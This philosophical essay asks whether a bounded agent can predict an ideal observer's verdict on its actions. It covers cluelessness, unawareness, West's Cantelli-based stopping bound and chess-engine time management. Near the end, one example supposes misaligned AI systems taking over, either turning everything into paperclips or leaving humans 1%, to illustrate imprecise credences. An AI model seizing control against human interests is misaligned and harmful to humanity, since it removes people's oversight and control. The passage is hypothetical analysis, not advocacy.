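# Can a bounded agent predict an omniscient observer's verdict on its actions?

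## The observer, the agent and three kinds of verdict

Philosophers often assess an action by asking how a hypothetical judge, usually called the ideal observer, would assess it. This observer knows every relevant fact, reasons without error, or both. Real agents lack facts, especially about the future, and they lack the time and memory to work out everything that follows from the facts they have. Decision theorists call an agent with limited computing power "bounded". Such an agent may still want to act in ways the observer would approve of, but it cannot consult a hypothetical observer, so it has to act on a guess about what the observer would conclude.

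Writers in ethics, epistemology and decision theory disagree about whether that guess can be good enough to guide the agent's choices. Some think an honest best guess is good enough. Others think the agent can't predict the observer's judgement, at least for choices with far-reaching effects, and still others think a limited agent should be held to a different standard. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "verdict", which covers at least three judgements that can differ for the same act.

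### One planting decision, judged three ways

In an invented case, a farmer has to choose in mid-April between planting maize now and waiting two weeks. If no killing frost follows, planting now earns her $6,000 more than waiting, because the crop gets a longer season. If one does, she has to replant and ends up $14,000 worse off than if she had waited. Her notebook records the March rainfall and the date of the last hard frost for each of twenty springs.

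She counts five springs in which frost came late enough to kill an early crop, puts the chance at 25%, and works out that early planting comes out $1,000 ahead on average. The neighbour who lends her the seed drill wants it back tomorrow, so she plants. This March was dry, however, and she did not stop to sort the notebook by rainfall. Sorting it would have given her these figures:

| March weather | Springs | Killing frosts | Chance of frost | Average gain from planting early |
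|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10 | 4 | 40% | −$2,000 |
| Wet | 10 | 1 | 10% | +$4,000 |
| All springs | 20 | 5 | 25% | +$1,000 |

As it turns out, no frost comes.

The *full-facts verdict* is the judgement of an observer who knows everything that would follow from the act. This observer would have told the farmer to plant early and put the advantage at $6,000. The *full-reasoning verdict* is the judgement that flawless reasoning would reach from the farmer's own evidence, without knowing that the frost will stay away. If we assume, for simplicity, that the right way to read her notebook is to take the frost rate in springs like this one, that verdict is −$2,000, so she should have waited. The *conduct verdict* is the judgement of whether she acted reasonably given what she knew and could work out. Most people would say she did fine, because she had kept records for twenty years, used them,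 and had only a day to decide. They might say otherwise if she had had an idle fortnight before the decision.

V* is the number the observer would give for how much better one action is than another, positive if the observer favours the action named first. The agent's current estimate of that number is v. The farmer's v for planting early rather than waiting was +$1,000. This was a *sign flip* relative to the full-reasoning verdict, because the observer would have ranked waiting above early planting. She got the sign right relative to the full-facts verdict, but by luck.

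Both of her limits keep her from predicting the full-facts verdict. She cannot see the weather in May, and she could not calculate it even from a complete record of the April atmosphere. Only her limited computation keeps her from predicting the full-reasoning verdict, since her notebook and her memory of March contained everything it needs. An hour with a pencil would have been enough here, though in harder cases a lifetime would not be. The conduct verdict allows for both limits, which makes it the easiest of the three to predict. It may still be harder than it looks, because someone has to decide how much checking was reasonable, and an agent who has carelessly missed something may not realize she was careless.

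The full-reasoning observer knows every logical consequence of what it already believes, an ability philosophers call *logical omniscience*. Anyone who can multiply already believes enough to settle whether 8,633 is prime, but most people would have to do some calculation to find that it is 89 times 97. The standard theory of probability does not account for that calculation, because its axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent who obeyed the axioms perfectly would never be unsure whether 8,633 is prime, but no bounded agent obeys them perfectly.

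Ethics has long distinguished judging an act from judging the person who did it. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, calls an action morally right if an omniscient observer would approve of it, and morally justified if it is appropriate for the agent given limits that are not her own fault. The same observer can make both judgements, because it also knows which facts the farmer had no means of knowing. Kawall ties praise and blame to justification. He also describes the reverse of ordinary bad luck, in which a man adds fluoride to a village's water to poison the villagers but happens to add the ideal amount and strengthens their teeth. The act is right, but the man deserves no credit for it.

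### Where the observer comes from

The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the ideal observer its best-known form in 1952. He proposed that applying an ethical term such as "right" to an act means saying that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth's observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts and "omnipercipient", meaning able to picture all those facts vividly at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. The restriction to non-ethical facts keeps the definition from being circular. If the observer already knew which acts are right, its reaction could not explain what rightness is.

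Firth remarked that any plausible description of such an observer would be a partial description of God. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes this remark as a sign of over-idealising and traces the idea to more modest versions in David Hume and Adam Smith. On Smith's account, people first learn to see themselves through the eyes of those around them. They then notice that actual onlookers are often biased or misinformed, so they imagine a bystander who is neither. This spectator is well informed and fair, but far from omniscient. Kawall reports that later theorists commonly require the observer to know everything about the case, and many require omniscience.

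Firth used the observer to define rightness. He did not tell anyone to imitate the observer when deciding what to do, and a person can act rightly by his definition without thinking about the observer at all. Prediction becomes relevant when an agent wants to use the observer's verdict as a guide.

DiGiovanni (2026) makes that use explicit in *Cluelessness*, a post on a discussion forum for people who try to do as much good as they can. The post starts from a premise about preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds, which count everyone affected, however distant. To justify that preference, the agent must in some sense "expect" that an idealised version of itself would give A the higher expected value. The premise puts "expect" in quotation marks because the agent doesn't need a literal number. It only needs to weigh the conclusions its idealised self might reach by how plausible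 each one is and how much is at stake in it. DiGiovanni then argues that nobody is in a position to expect this when choosing on impartial grounds.

Writers describe this idealised self differently. In *Whose expected value?*, Clifton (2025) describes a full-reasoning observer, an agent with the same evidence as us but vastly greater powers of reasoning, able to consider an exhaustive and very finely divided set of hypotheses. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, an entry in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni, treats the premise as a claim about an evaluator who has more facts than the agent, though not all of them. Its central example is a researcher who has examined evidence that the agent cannot inspect and who reports only her conclusion, much as a physician tells a patient which treatment is better.

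DiGiovanni's wording seems to fit Clifton's reading better. The idealised self in the premise combines possible consequences into an expected value, and an observer who already knew which consequences would occur would not need one. The critique is still right that a trustworthy report from someone who knows more changes what one should expect.

A coin toss shows the difference between the two observers. Before the toss, an observer with the agent's evidence and unlimited computing power would still give heads a 50% chance, because that evidence doesn't determine the force and angle of the throw. An observer with all the facts would know how the coin will land. An argument that the agent can predict the observer's verdict, or that it can't, may therefore be sound for one observer and fail for the other.

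### Expecting a verdict one cannot see

The ordinary mathematical tool for estimating an unknown number is the *conditional expectation*: the average of the values the number might take, each weighted by its probability given some body of evidence. The full-facts verdict on early planting will be either +$6,000 or −$14,000, depending on the frost. Given only the overall record of five frosts in twenty springs, its expectation is

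0.75 × 6,000 + 0.25 × (−14,000) = +1,000.

Given that March was dry, it is

0.60 × 6,000 + 0.40 × (−14,000) = −2,000.

So the full-reasoning verdict is the conditional expectation of the full-facts verdict given everything the agent knows. The farmer also calculated a conditional expectation correctly, but she conditioned on only part of what she knew. Other failures of computation include making arithmetic mistakes and never thinking of a possibility at all.

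Under the law of total expectation, a person's present expectation equals the average, weighted by probability, of the expectations she might hold after learning more. In February, the farmer doesn't know what March will bring, but she can foresee that once she knows, her expectation will be either −$2,000 or +$4,000, with equal chances if the record is a guide. The average of those is +$1,000, which is what she should expect in February.

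Clifton proposes a similar principle for the ideal reasoner, called Ideal Reflection. Let X and Y be the unknown values of two actions, E the agent's expectation and E* the ideal agent's. Then E[X] should be greater than E[Y] if and only if E[E*[X]] is greater than E[E*[Y]]. In other words, the agent should rank the actions by the values it expects the ideal agent to assign them. Clifton distinguishes this from the law of total expectation, which describes a perfect reasoner who is waiting for evidence. Ideal Reflection instead concerns better reasoning about the same evidence. Unlike the law, which is a theorem, it is a norm that Clifton finds plausible but does not claim to prove.

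When the better judge is a real person, deferring to her means allowing for evidence she may lack. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that to treat an adviser as a guru is, roughly, to believe what you expect she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. The best agronomist in the county, for example, may not know that cold air collects in the low corner of this field. The full-reasoning observer has the farmer's evidence by definition, so the farmer doesn't need to make this allowance.

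### What would count as predicting the verdict

One common test of a forecaster is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is useful, but it is a weaker property than it sounds. A forecaster who says "50% heads" before every toss of a fair coin is calibrated in the long run but gives no information about which tosses will land heads. The forecaster isn't at fault here, because the evidence doesn't justify a more confident forecast.

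The evidence on frost does support a sharper forecast. Suppose the pattern in the notebook holds. One forecaster says 25% every spring, and another says 40% after a dry March and 10% after a wet one. Both are calibrated. A farmer who follows the first forecaster plants early every year and gains an average of $1,000 a year over always waiting. A farmer who follows the second plants early only after a wet March, and gains $4,000 in half the years and nothing in the rest, or $2,000 a year on average. The second forecast is worth twice as much, but a check on calibration alone would not tell the two apart. Similarly, an agent estimating V* might well be calibrated if it gave each action a 50% chance of being the better one in every comparison, but its estimates would not help it choose.

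Asking whether the agent can predict the verdict is therefore too coarse, because the question combines three separate abilities. The agent might identify the sign of V*, which shows which action the observer would favour. It might estimate the size of V*. Or it might know how reliable its own estimate is. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Predicting only the sign of a verdict seems the least demanding task. For a choice between two actions, the sign of the full-reasoning verdict is enough, because that observer has already weighed the gains and losses. The sign of the full-facts verdict can mislead. After a dry March the frost stays away six times in ten, so a farmer who always predicts "early planting will prove better" is right more often than not. But if she acts on the prediction she loses an average of $2,000 a year, because in ten such years four frosts cost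 her $56,000 and six good seasons bring in only $36,000. She should be guided by the average of the possible verdicts, which can have the opposite sign from the most likely one. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to manage with rough comparisons and no numbers. Clifton concedes that he has no full account of what makes such a comparison a judgement about expectations rather than about medians or most likely values.

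The size of the advantage matters again once the choice involves any other cost. If the neighbour charges $1,500 to lend the drill this week and nothing later, an advantage of $1,000 no longer justifies planting now, but one of $4,000 still does.

The reliability of an estimate affects when an agent should stop thinking. Two farmers may both estimate +$1,000, but one is confident that more work on the notebook would shift the figure by at most $100, while the other knows it could shift by thousands. The first can plant, but the second has a reason to spend the evening sorting springs by rainfall if planting can wait. Kawall argues that a person can know how an ideal observer would react without being certain of it or knowing that she knows. This is a fair claim about what knowledge requires, but it doesn't explain how an agent with limited time can tell whether to act on an estimate or keep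 working on it.

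## The view that a best guess is a usable estimate

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, proposes a way for an agent to forecast how far her estimate would move if she kept thinking. An agent who could do this would know when to stop and act on her estimate. West is replying to DiGiovanni, whose case against predicting the observer's verdict rests on *unawareness*, meaning that many possible consequences of an action have not occurred to the agent, or have occurred to her only in rough outline. West accepts that people are unaware in this sense, but he thinks they can often act sensibly on a best guess anyway.

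DiGiovanni, posting as antimonyanthony, has tried to state what people on West's side believe. On his account, roughly, a precise expected value for each action may feel arbitrary, but this only reflects how hard it is for imperfect agents to come up with principled numbers, and such agents should still rate actions by precise expected values. Michael Dickens defends a similar position, with less mathematics than West, in *Reasons to act on your best guess*. West and Dickens both entered their essays in the competition for critiques of DiGiovanni, which drew 76 essays in August 2026. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, list both on the judges' shortlist but not among the winners. They add that even the winning essays did not significantly change the minds of the three judges, who included DiGiovanni.

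### Unawareness as unfinished computation

West's first example is a campaign against eating beef. People who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and smaller animals spend more days in factory farms for each calorie they provide. Together, these facts suggest that the campaign could increase the total number of days animals spend in factory farms. Suppose a campaigner knows both facts but has never combined them, and a friend points out this implication. Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, so it implies that she has learned nothing. Yet people change their minds when they hear such arguments, and West thinks they are right to.

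DiGiovanni would say that the campaigner's picture of the consequences was too coarse to give the campaign a well-defined expected value. He would also infer that, because one overlooked consideration reversed her judgement, others may reverse it again. He calls this inference the *pessimistic induction*. West thinks she had all the facts and lacked only the computation that combines them. On his account, her earlier estimate came from an unfinished calculation, much like that of the farmer who had not sorted her notebook by rainfall, so V* in his model is the full-reasoning verdict.

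This diagnosis makes the problem look more manageable. An agent cannot make new evidence arrive, but she has some control over the order in which she thinks about the evidence she has. She can also record how much each round of thinking changed her mind.

### From future changes of mind to a bound

Let v₁, v₂, v₃, ... be the agent's successive estimates of V*. West assumes that these form a *martingale*, meaning that the agent expects no change, on average, from one estimate to the next. If she expects more thought to lower her estimate, she should lower it now. An agent who fails to do this can lose money. Suppose she values a bet at $60 tonight and will predictably value it at $50 in the morning. A bookmaker who knows this can sell her the bet tonight for $60 and buy it back in the morning for $50, making $10. West cites theorems about limited reasoners to support the assumption, though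 for an actual person it describes an ideal.

He then defines R as the total squared movement she expects in her estimate if she keeps reflecting. Squaring makes the steps easy to add up. If two future steps are a and b, the squared distance they cover together is

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

In a martingale the last term averages zero, because b averages zero whatever the value of a. The same holds for any number of steps, so the expected squared distance between today's estimate and the estimate at the end of reflection is the sum of the expected squared steps. R is therefore also the variance of V* around v. An agent who can forecast how much she will change her mind can use that forecast to measure how far her present estimate may be from the observer's.

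West bounds the probability of a sign flip with Cantelli's inequality, a standard result about how often a quantity can fall far below its mean:

P(sign flip) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R).

To prove the bound, take v to be positive and let D = v − V*, which has mean zero and variance R. A flip requires D to be at least v, so for any u ≥ 0 it also requires (D + u)² to be at least (v + u)². The probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches a positive threshold is at most its average divided by that threshold, so the probability of a flip is at most (R + u²)/(v + u)². Choosing u = R/v minimizes this fraction and gives the bound above, R/(R + v²).

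The bound depends on the size of v relative to the square root of R. It is 50% when the two are equal, 20% when v is twice the square root of R, and 5% when v is about 4.4 times as large as the square root. An agent can choose a tolerance in advance and stop deliberating once the bound falls below it.

### A worked example

Suppose that the considerations an agent has found so far sum to v = 3 in favour of A. Three remain. She knows that one is worth 2 and the other two are worth 1 each, but she does not know which action each favours, so she gives even odds independently. Then

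R = 2² + 1² + 1² = 6,

and the bound is 1/(1 + 9/6) = 0.40. The exact probability is much lower. Her ranking flips only if all three considerations favour B, which gives 3 − 2 − 1 − 1 = −1. Every other combination leaves A ahead by at least 1. The chance that all three favour B is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8.

The bound is loose because it has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance, including some very unlike this one. For example, V* might be 5 with probability 60% and slightly below zero with probability 40%. That distribution also has a mean of about 3 and a variance of about 6, but its flip probability is 40%. Someone who knows only v and R cannot rule it out. The agent in the example can rule it out because she knows that the remaining considerations are small and independent, and that all of them would have to go against her.

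As long as R is right, a loose bound never understates the risk, but it can keep an agent thinking long after she could safely have stopped. If v had been 5, the three considerations, which are worth only 4 together, could not have reversed her ranking, yet the bound would still have been 19%.

The martingale assumption also affects the result. Suppose the agent is an optimist whose first estimates usually come down by 2 on reflection. If she ignores this, she will use v = 3 when she should expect a value of 1. With the variance still at 6, she will get a bound of 40% when the correct bound is 6/7, or about 86%.

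The order in which she takes up the considerations makes no difference to where she ends, but it makes a large difference to how soon she can stop:

| Order of reflection | R at the start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest first | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

If she starts with the consideration worth 2, one round of thinking removes two thirds of the expected squared movement, but if she leaves it until last, two thirds still remains after two rounds.

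### Estimating R without a list

Unlike the agent in the example, an unaware agent has no list of what she has yet to consider, so she has to estimate R from her past changes of mind. West suggests a "stick-breaking" model, in which the total movement is like a stick and each new consideration breaks off part of what is left. The pieces tend to get shorter, so the ones already broken off give her some idea of how much remains.

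West leaves out the formulas, but a simplified version shows the principle. Suppose the agent assumes that each update will be half the size of the one before. Her first three considerations moved her estimate by +8, −4 and +2, so v is 6, and she expects further updates of size 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Then R = 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and the bound on a sign flip is just under 4%, which is low enough by most standards for her to stop.

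But she keeps going, and the fourth consideration turns out to be worth −5, which lowers her estimate to 1. If she applies the halving rule again, starting from 5, R rises to about 8.3 and the bound to 89%. In West's own chart, an unexpectedly large change at the sixth step also increases the estimated uncertainty. A full stick-breaking model lets the size of each break vary at random, so it would allow for surprises better than this simplified one.

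Still, the jump from 4% to 89% exposes the weakest part of the case, which is that the agent had to get R from her own model. Her arithmetic was correct, and Cantelli's inequality needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does need the right R. An agent who has overlooked a large consideration will probably also have overlooked the movement it will cause. So the bound can look most reassuring to the agent who understands her situation least, provided nothing has surprised her yet.

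West acknowledges much of this. He doesn't claim that an agent's information is good, and he grants that her best guess about the long-run future may be quite bad. He also doesn't promise a small bound. If she woke up every day to a new consideration that wildly changed her estimate, there would be no limit to how confused she should expect to be. R would then be enormous and the bound close to 100%, so she would at least know not to trust the sign of v. Under West's conditional rule, an agent can act when v is large compared with the movement she has good reason to expect, and should hold off or keep thinking when v is small.

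### Whether large considerations come first

The rule is practical only if R falls reasonably fast. West expects it to because he thinks deliberation tends to turn up the largest considerations first, at least as the agent measures size, though he calls this claim controversial. Someone choosing between two research projects will begin with how quickly each could finish and how useful the results would be. She will consider which project her friend Bob thinks is cooler only after very long deliberation. Bob might become an influential politician in five years, in which case his opinion was the most important consideration all along. West replies that, given her model of the world, she was still right to consider Bob's opinion last.

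That reply protects the agent from blame, but it doesn't show that her value for R was accurate. The stopping rule requires that the considerations people leave until later actually move their estimates less. This is a stronger claim than the almost trivial one that people begin with what they expect to matter most. West recognises that it is partly empirical. If he is right, it should be rare for people to think hard about a question and only much later discover a decisive consideration that they could have worked out from facts they already had. He admits that a persuasive data set is hard to construct, but in his own experience, the most compelling sign flips came from missing facts and not from unfinished reasoning.

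West had asked DiGiovanni a month earlier, in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session of July 2026, for the clearest known example of a sign flip, meaning a case where people were confident of one answer, met a new consideration, and became confident of the opposite. DiGiovanni thought this test was too strict, because a consideration that moves someone from a very uncertain "probably good" to a very uncertain "probably bad" is already some evidence that the first judgement was not robust. His best candidate for West's test was the switch from beef to smaller animals, which also opens West's post.

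West was unimpressed, because he remembered discussing that problem at one of his first conferences on effective altruism, the movement both men belong to, and thought he had read about it in a post from 2007. He added that discussions at those conferences now sound like more precise versions of what people were saying in 2016. DiGiovanni answered that people can know of a risk in general terms and still give it too little weight, because they have not worked out the specific ways it could happen.

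DiGiovanni's answer seems to me the more damaging to the size-ordering claim. R depends on when working through a consideration moves the estimate, not on when someone first names it. Someone may list a vague worry years before anyone works through it, so we can't tell from old records of discussion whether the big updates came early.

Another participant in the session doubted that such a young movement could supply the relevant evidence, and suggested looking at what people believed a thousand years ago. Alchemists searching for eternal life, for example, developed gunpowder, presumably with no idea of guns. West said he found such historical examples less compelling than they first appear, but agreed that a failure to find sign flips so far does not mean there will be none in future. The alchemists' case probably falls outside his model, because they lacked facts about chemistry and warfare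 that no amount of reflection would have supplied. It is therefore evidence against predicting the full-facts verdict, but is not much evidence either way about predicting the full-reasoning one.

### The comparison with a chess engine

Chess is convenient for West because the rules and the position determine how good each move is. With unlimited computation, a player could work out every consequence, so the full-facts and full-reasoning verdicts are the same. Real chess programs have limited time, so they have to decide when to stop calculating.

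Most chess programs search in passes, each looking further ahead than the one before. Chess Programming Wiki's *Time Management* explains that such a program can break off a pass and fall back on the best move from the previous one. It therefore always has a current best guess. West illustrates the decision to stop with a program whose preferred move changes on its sixteenth pass, so it keeps searching. The preference changes back on the eighteenth pass and then holds, and the program stops after the twentieth. West compares this to the pessimistic induction, in that the more often the best move has changed, the less reason there is to settle for the current one.

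The source code of Stockfish, a leading chess program, largely bears out the comparison. The program multiplies a planned thinking time by several factors. One of them grows when the evaluation of the position is falling, and another shrinks when the best move has stayed the same for more than eight passes. The factor that resembles West's R most closely is

0.9929 + 1.8519 × (recent changes of best move ÷ number of parallel searches).

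The program halves its running count of changes on every pass, so recent changes weigh more than old ones. With a single search, one change on the latest pass nearly triples the time available, other things equal, by raising the factor from about 0.99 with no changes to about 2.84. After two further passes without a change, the factor falls to about 1.46.

None of this code calculates a variance or bounds the probability of a sign flip. The rule also counts changes of the preferred move, while R measures how much an estimate changes. In a reply to a comment, West describes the stopping rule as a heuristic that Cantelli's theorem supports. That fairly explains why such a rule might make sense, but the program relies on fixed numbers that its developers found by testing.

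Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200916-1856* (2020) records a change that doubled the weight of recent best-move changes, after a new method had made the program's evaluations more stable. The developers tested the change over about 102,000 fast games and 186,000 slower ones, and it gained roughly 0.8 points of Elo, the rating scale for chess strength, in each set. Each game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, so anyone could count the results. West concedes that the program benefits from this sort of tuning, and that we presumably lack comparable knowledge about how to do good.

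He would like someone to vary the program's settings and measure the effect on its play. If the method worked only with a finely tuned threshold, he says, the analogy would be weaker. The 2020 change offers a little evidence in his favour. It doubled an important setting and altered the program's strength by less than one point, so the exact value may not matter much, at least in chess.

The comments on West's post focus on whether chess is a good model for the decisions he cares about. Jim Buhler asked what would have to change for the argument to fail, such as hiding the opponent's pieces from the player, and whether that game would be any less like real life. West answered that Cantelli's inequality is a basic result of probability theory and would still apply. It would, but only to where the player's reasoning would settle given what she can see, and the move she settles on could still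 lose to a hidden piece.

Pedro Afonso objected that chess programs judge positions well because their developers trained them on many games, so a new position resembles ones they have already handled. He added that they can fail badly when a position is unfamiliar, and that nobody can assume the future will be familiar. West agreed that some scepticism about the estimate of R is warranted. He still thought it was progress to replace the question of whether expected values are well defined with the question of how large v is compared with R.

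### Ordinary choices and unstated reasons

Dickens argues that if unawareness made it impossible to justify a preference, it would do so for every decision, not only for those that affect the distant future. Someone about to eat a sandwich, for example, has not considered every effect it might have on her.

DiGiovanni had argued that the sandwich is different because we understand the relevant mechanisms well enough to predict that it will not kill us, and because we have a long record of harmless sandwiches. Dickens replies that our understanding of mechanisms cannot, by definition, cover those nobody has thought of, so the prediction depends entirely on the record. But nobody has eaten this particular sandwich before, so relying on the record means judging that past sandwiches are relevant to it. Dickens thinks people make the same kind of judgement, on weaker evidence, when they reason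 about the far future. He sees a continuous scale of predictability, from dice through geopolitics to the distant future, and no justified place to draw a line across it.

Buhler's related worry in *The Train to Arbitraryland* is that it is unclear at what point an agent's understanding stops being detailed enough for her to trust her best guess. DiGiovanni recognises some version of the problem, but he places decisions about the impartial good beyond that point, wherever exactly it lies. He later clarified that he sees no difference in kind between sandwiches and the far future, but he claims that the uncertainty about far-reaching effects is so much greater that comparisons become arbitrary.

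I think Dickens shows that unawareness alone does not rule out a usable estimate, since every successful decision has involved some unawareness. He does not show that an estimate remains usable however great the unawareness becomes. The farmer's records of twenty springs help her predict the next one. They would be much less help in predicting what farming on the same land will be like in a thousand years, though there is no particular year at which they stop being useful.

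Dickens also argues that people can have good reasons for a belief without being able to say what they are. He borrows a story in which a traveller is dying of thirst in a desert. A driver who is perfectly selfish and very good at reading faces offers to take her to town if she will pay him $100 on arrival. If she is perfectly selfish too, she will have no reason to pay once she gets there. The driver sees this in her face and leaves her behind. Dickens says that most formal decision theories cannot explain why she should pay, but that ordinary people easily see that they should make the promise and keep it. He adds that mathematicians can often tell whether a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it, and that people could presumably learn from evidence before Bayes's theorem appeared in 1763.

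These examples show that people can make good judgements before they have a theory to justify them. The mathematicians are the most useful comparison for predicting a full-reasoning verdict, because a proof is something that unlimited reasoning would find. But mathematicians have corrected their intuitions many times after someone proved or refuted a conjecture. An altruist who feels that one plan is better for the next million years has had no such correction. DiGiovanni says he never demanded a formal justification. He asks only that the agent have more reason, on balance, to favour A than B.

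### Whether unknown effects cancel out

As a last defence, Dickens argues that unknown effects balance in expectation. He imagines that Alice has two piles of objects that he cannot see, and asks him which is heavier. She may have put more on the right because she is right-handed, or more on the left because English speakers read from left to right. Dickens would be surprised if the piles weighed exactly the same, but he thinks it reasonable to expect no difference on average.

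Alice then takes a pebble from the left pile and shows it to him. The left pile is now one pebble lighter, but Dickens is inclined to think this is evidence that it is the heavier one, because an object drawn at random is more likely to come from the bigger pile. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose all the objects weigh the same, one pile has 60 and the other 40, and either could be on the left. If Alice draws at random from all 100 objects and the pebble comes from the left, the chance that the left pile is the larger rises from 50% to 60%. It now leads by 59 to 40 or trails by 39 to 60, so its expected lead is

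0.6 × 19 − 0.4 × 21 = +3.

If Alice instead chose a pile by tossing a coin and then took an object from it, she learns nothing about the sizes from the draw, and the expected lead is 0.5 × 19 − 0.5 × 21 = −1. The same pebble can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how she picked it. Dickens notes this alternative and says that drawing from all the objects is the better analogy for altruistic decisions.

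One commenter called cancelling out the crux of the disagreement and objected that the pebble doesn't test it, because the pebble is informative enough to outweigh the weak reasons that came before. A proper test would use something trivial, such as a light wind that carries a little dust from one pile to the other. Anyone who would then bet that the dustier pile is heavier must have thought that the earlier reasons balanced exactly, and the commenter saw no grounds for thinking so.

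Dickens seems willing to accept this consequence. DiGiovanni had described someone who cannot tell whether a pause in AI development would do more good than harm, and who then learns that an open letter supporting a pause has grown from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. DiGiovanni thinks such weak evidence should leave her with no view. Dickens thinks she has learned something, provided the number grew faster than she expected. He grants that he might still waver between the two sides, but only because each further bit of thinking changes his view more than the extra 6,000 signatures do. This is close to West's view that an estimate can be usable while it is still changing. DiGiovanni commented that Dickens had missed the point of the example, which was that any definite answer would seem arbitrary.

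West's argument also relies on cancelling out, though he doesn't use the phrase. If the agent cannot predict the direction of her next change of mind, then the considerations she has not yet found must add nothing to her estimate on average, once she has allowed for what she knows about their direction. Someone who denies this for unknown effects will also reject West's claim that her estimates form a martingale, and without that claim there is no reason to treat R as the variance of V* around v.

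The strongest argument that unknown effects cancel out is based on symmetry. A question in *AMA* used an example from the philosopher James M. Joyce, in which an agent draws a coin from an urn. For every coin in the urn with a given bias towards its grey side, there is another with the opposite bias. The agent has no idea which coin she holds, but she should plainly put the chance of grey at one half. DiGiovanni agreed, but denied that the unknown effects of an action are like the urn, because an agent can have general reasons to think they are lopsided without knowing what any of them are.

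A commenter on DiGiovanni's summary of his argument took a similar remark as good news, because if we know which way our estimates lean, we can correct them. Correcting them is sound when we know the direction of the lean, and the martingale assumption requires it. But DiGiovanni thinks the general reasons point in both directions, and he sees no principled way to weigh them against each other. An agent in that position could not make West's calculation, because she would have no single value of v to put into it.

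## The view that the verdict is out of reach

Long before DiGiovanni wrote about unawareness, philosophers doubted that anyone could estimate the total effects of an act. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, James Lenman (2000) imagined a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who destroys a village but, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman named Angie, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman thought that ordinary acts have similarly far-reaching effects, because even a trivial act can change which people are later conceived, and those people go on to affect others. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total, so a theory that judges acts by their total consequences seems to give people very little help in deciding what to do.

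The bandit cannot predict the full-facts verdict, but he may still have an expectation of it. He has no more reason to think that sparing Angie will lead to a tyrant than that killing her will, since one of her descendants might stop one. If each such possibility is offset by an equally probable opposite one, the unknown effects add nothing to the expected value of sparing her, and the foreseeable good of saving her life is enough to decide the matter.

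In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for some decisions and rejected it for others. Helping an elderly woman across the road holds up traffic for a few seconds and may alter who is conceived that night, but there is no reason to think the resulting people will be better or worse than the ones they replace. Greaves called this *simple cluelessness*, and here the unknown effects cancel. In *complex cluelessness*, there are reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one action tend to be better than those of the other, and reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them. For example, paying for bed nets against malaria saves children's lives, but it probably also changes the size of the future population, which could be good or bad for everyone else. These reasons involve different mechanisms of different strengths, so they need not balance.

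Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) applies the *maximality rule* to this problem. Under this rule, an agent must prefer one action to another only if it does better on every reasonable assignment of probabilities. If the reasonable assignments disagree, she may choose either. Mogensen argues that many priorities effective altruists recommend are in tension with this rule, because the indirect effects are so important and so hard to assess. He concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory that fits a concern for the very long run, does not understate this uncertainty, and still supports the usual effective altruist priorities.

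### DiGiovanni's three premises

DiGiovanni argues from three premises for a more sweeping conclusion, that nobody is justified, on impartial grounds, in preferring any action to any other. The normative premise is that an impartial preference for A over B needs some basis for expecting that the idealised self would give A the higher expected value. The conceptual premise is that agents whose picture of the consequences is too coarse have no argument for expecting the idealised value of A to be higher than that of B, or lower, or equal. The empirical premise is that everyone's picture of the total consequences is that coarse.

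He limits the conclusion to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values. A person who cannot compare the total consequences of lying and telling the truth may still have good reasons to be honest or compassionate.

Some philosophers reject the normative premise because they think people can choose well by rules of thumb without comparing expected values. DiGiovanni answers that a rule of thumb supports an impartial preference only if there is some reason to think it tracks the consequences. Others find it obvious that some actions are impartially better, and so think any argument to the contrary has a false premise. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can perceive this directly. On his view, the overall balance of an action's consequences is what makes it impartially better, so confidence that it is better has to come from confidence about the consequences.

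Much of DiGiovanni's case for the conceptual premise is that any precise number would be arbitrary. Greaves and William MacAskill object that unawareness is no worse in principle than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases the agent lacks information about what will happen. DiGiovanni replies that a person who is merely uncertain can still specify the outcomes she is weighing. Someone betting on a die can list six results, but a person thinking about the next million years has only broad descriptions, each covering a vast number of possible worlds that differ enormously in value.

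*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) illustrates this with the description "misaligned AI takes over", meaning that AI systems with aims contrary to human interests gain control. In one version, they turn everything within reach into paperclips. In another, they leave 1% of it to humans. One reasonable person might put the chances of these versions, given a takeover, at 80% and 20%, and another might put them the other way round. If we add invented values of 0 for the first version and 10 for the second, the expected value of a takeover is 2 using the first person's probabilities and 8 using the second's. DiGiovanni thinks the agent should keep both results, and all others that seem equally defensible, instead of choosing one.

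A belief represented in this way is an *imprecise credence*, and philosophers call the set of admissible probability assignments a *representor*. DiGiovanni admits that the set's boundaries will be somewhat arbitrary too, and defends it only as the least bad way to formalise a vague state of mind. When a participant in *AMA* asked what determines which assignments belong in the set, he said he has no complete standard. He suggests trying to set a precise credence in the usual way and, whenever the choice among several seems arbitrary, including them all.

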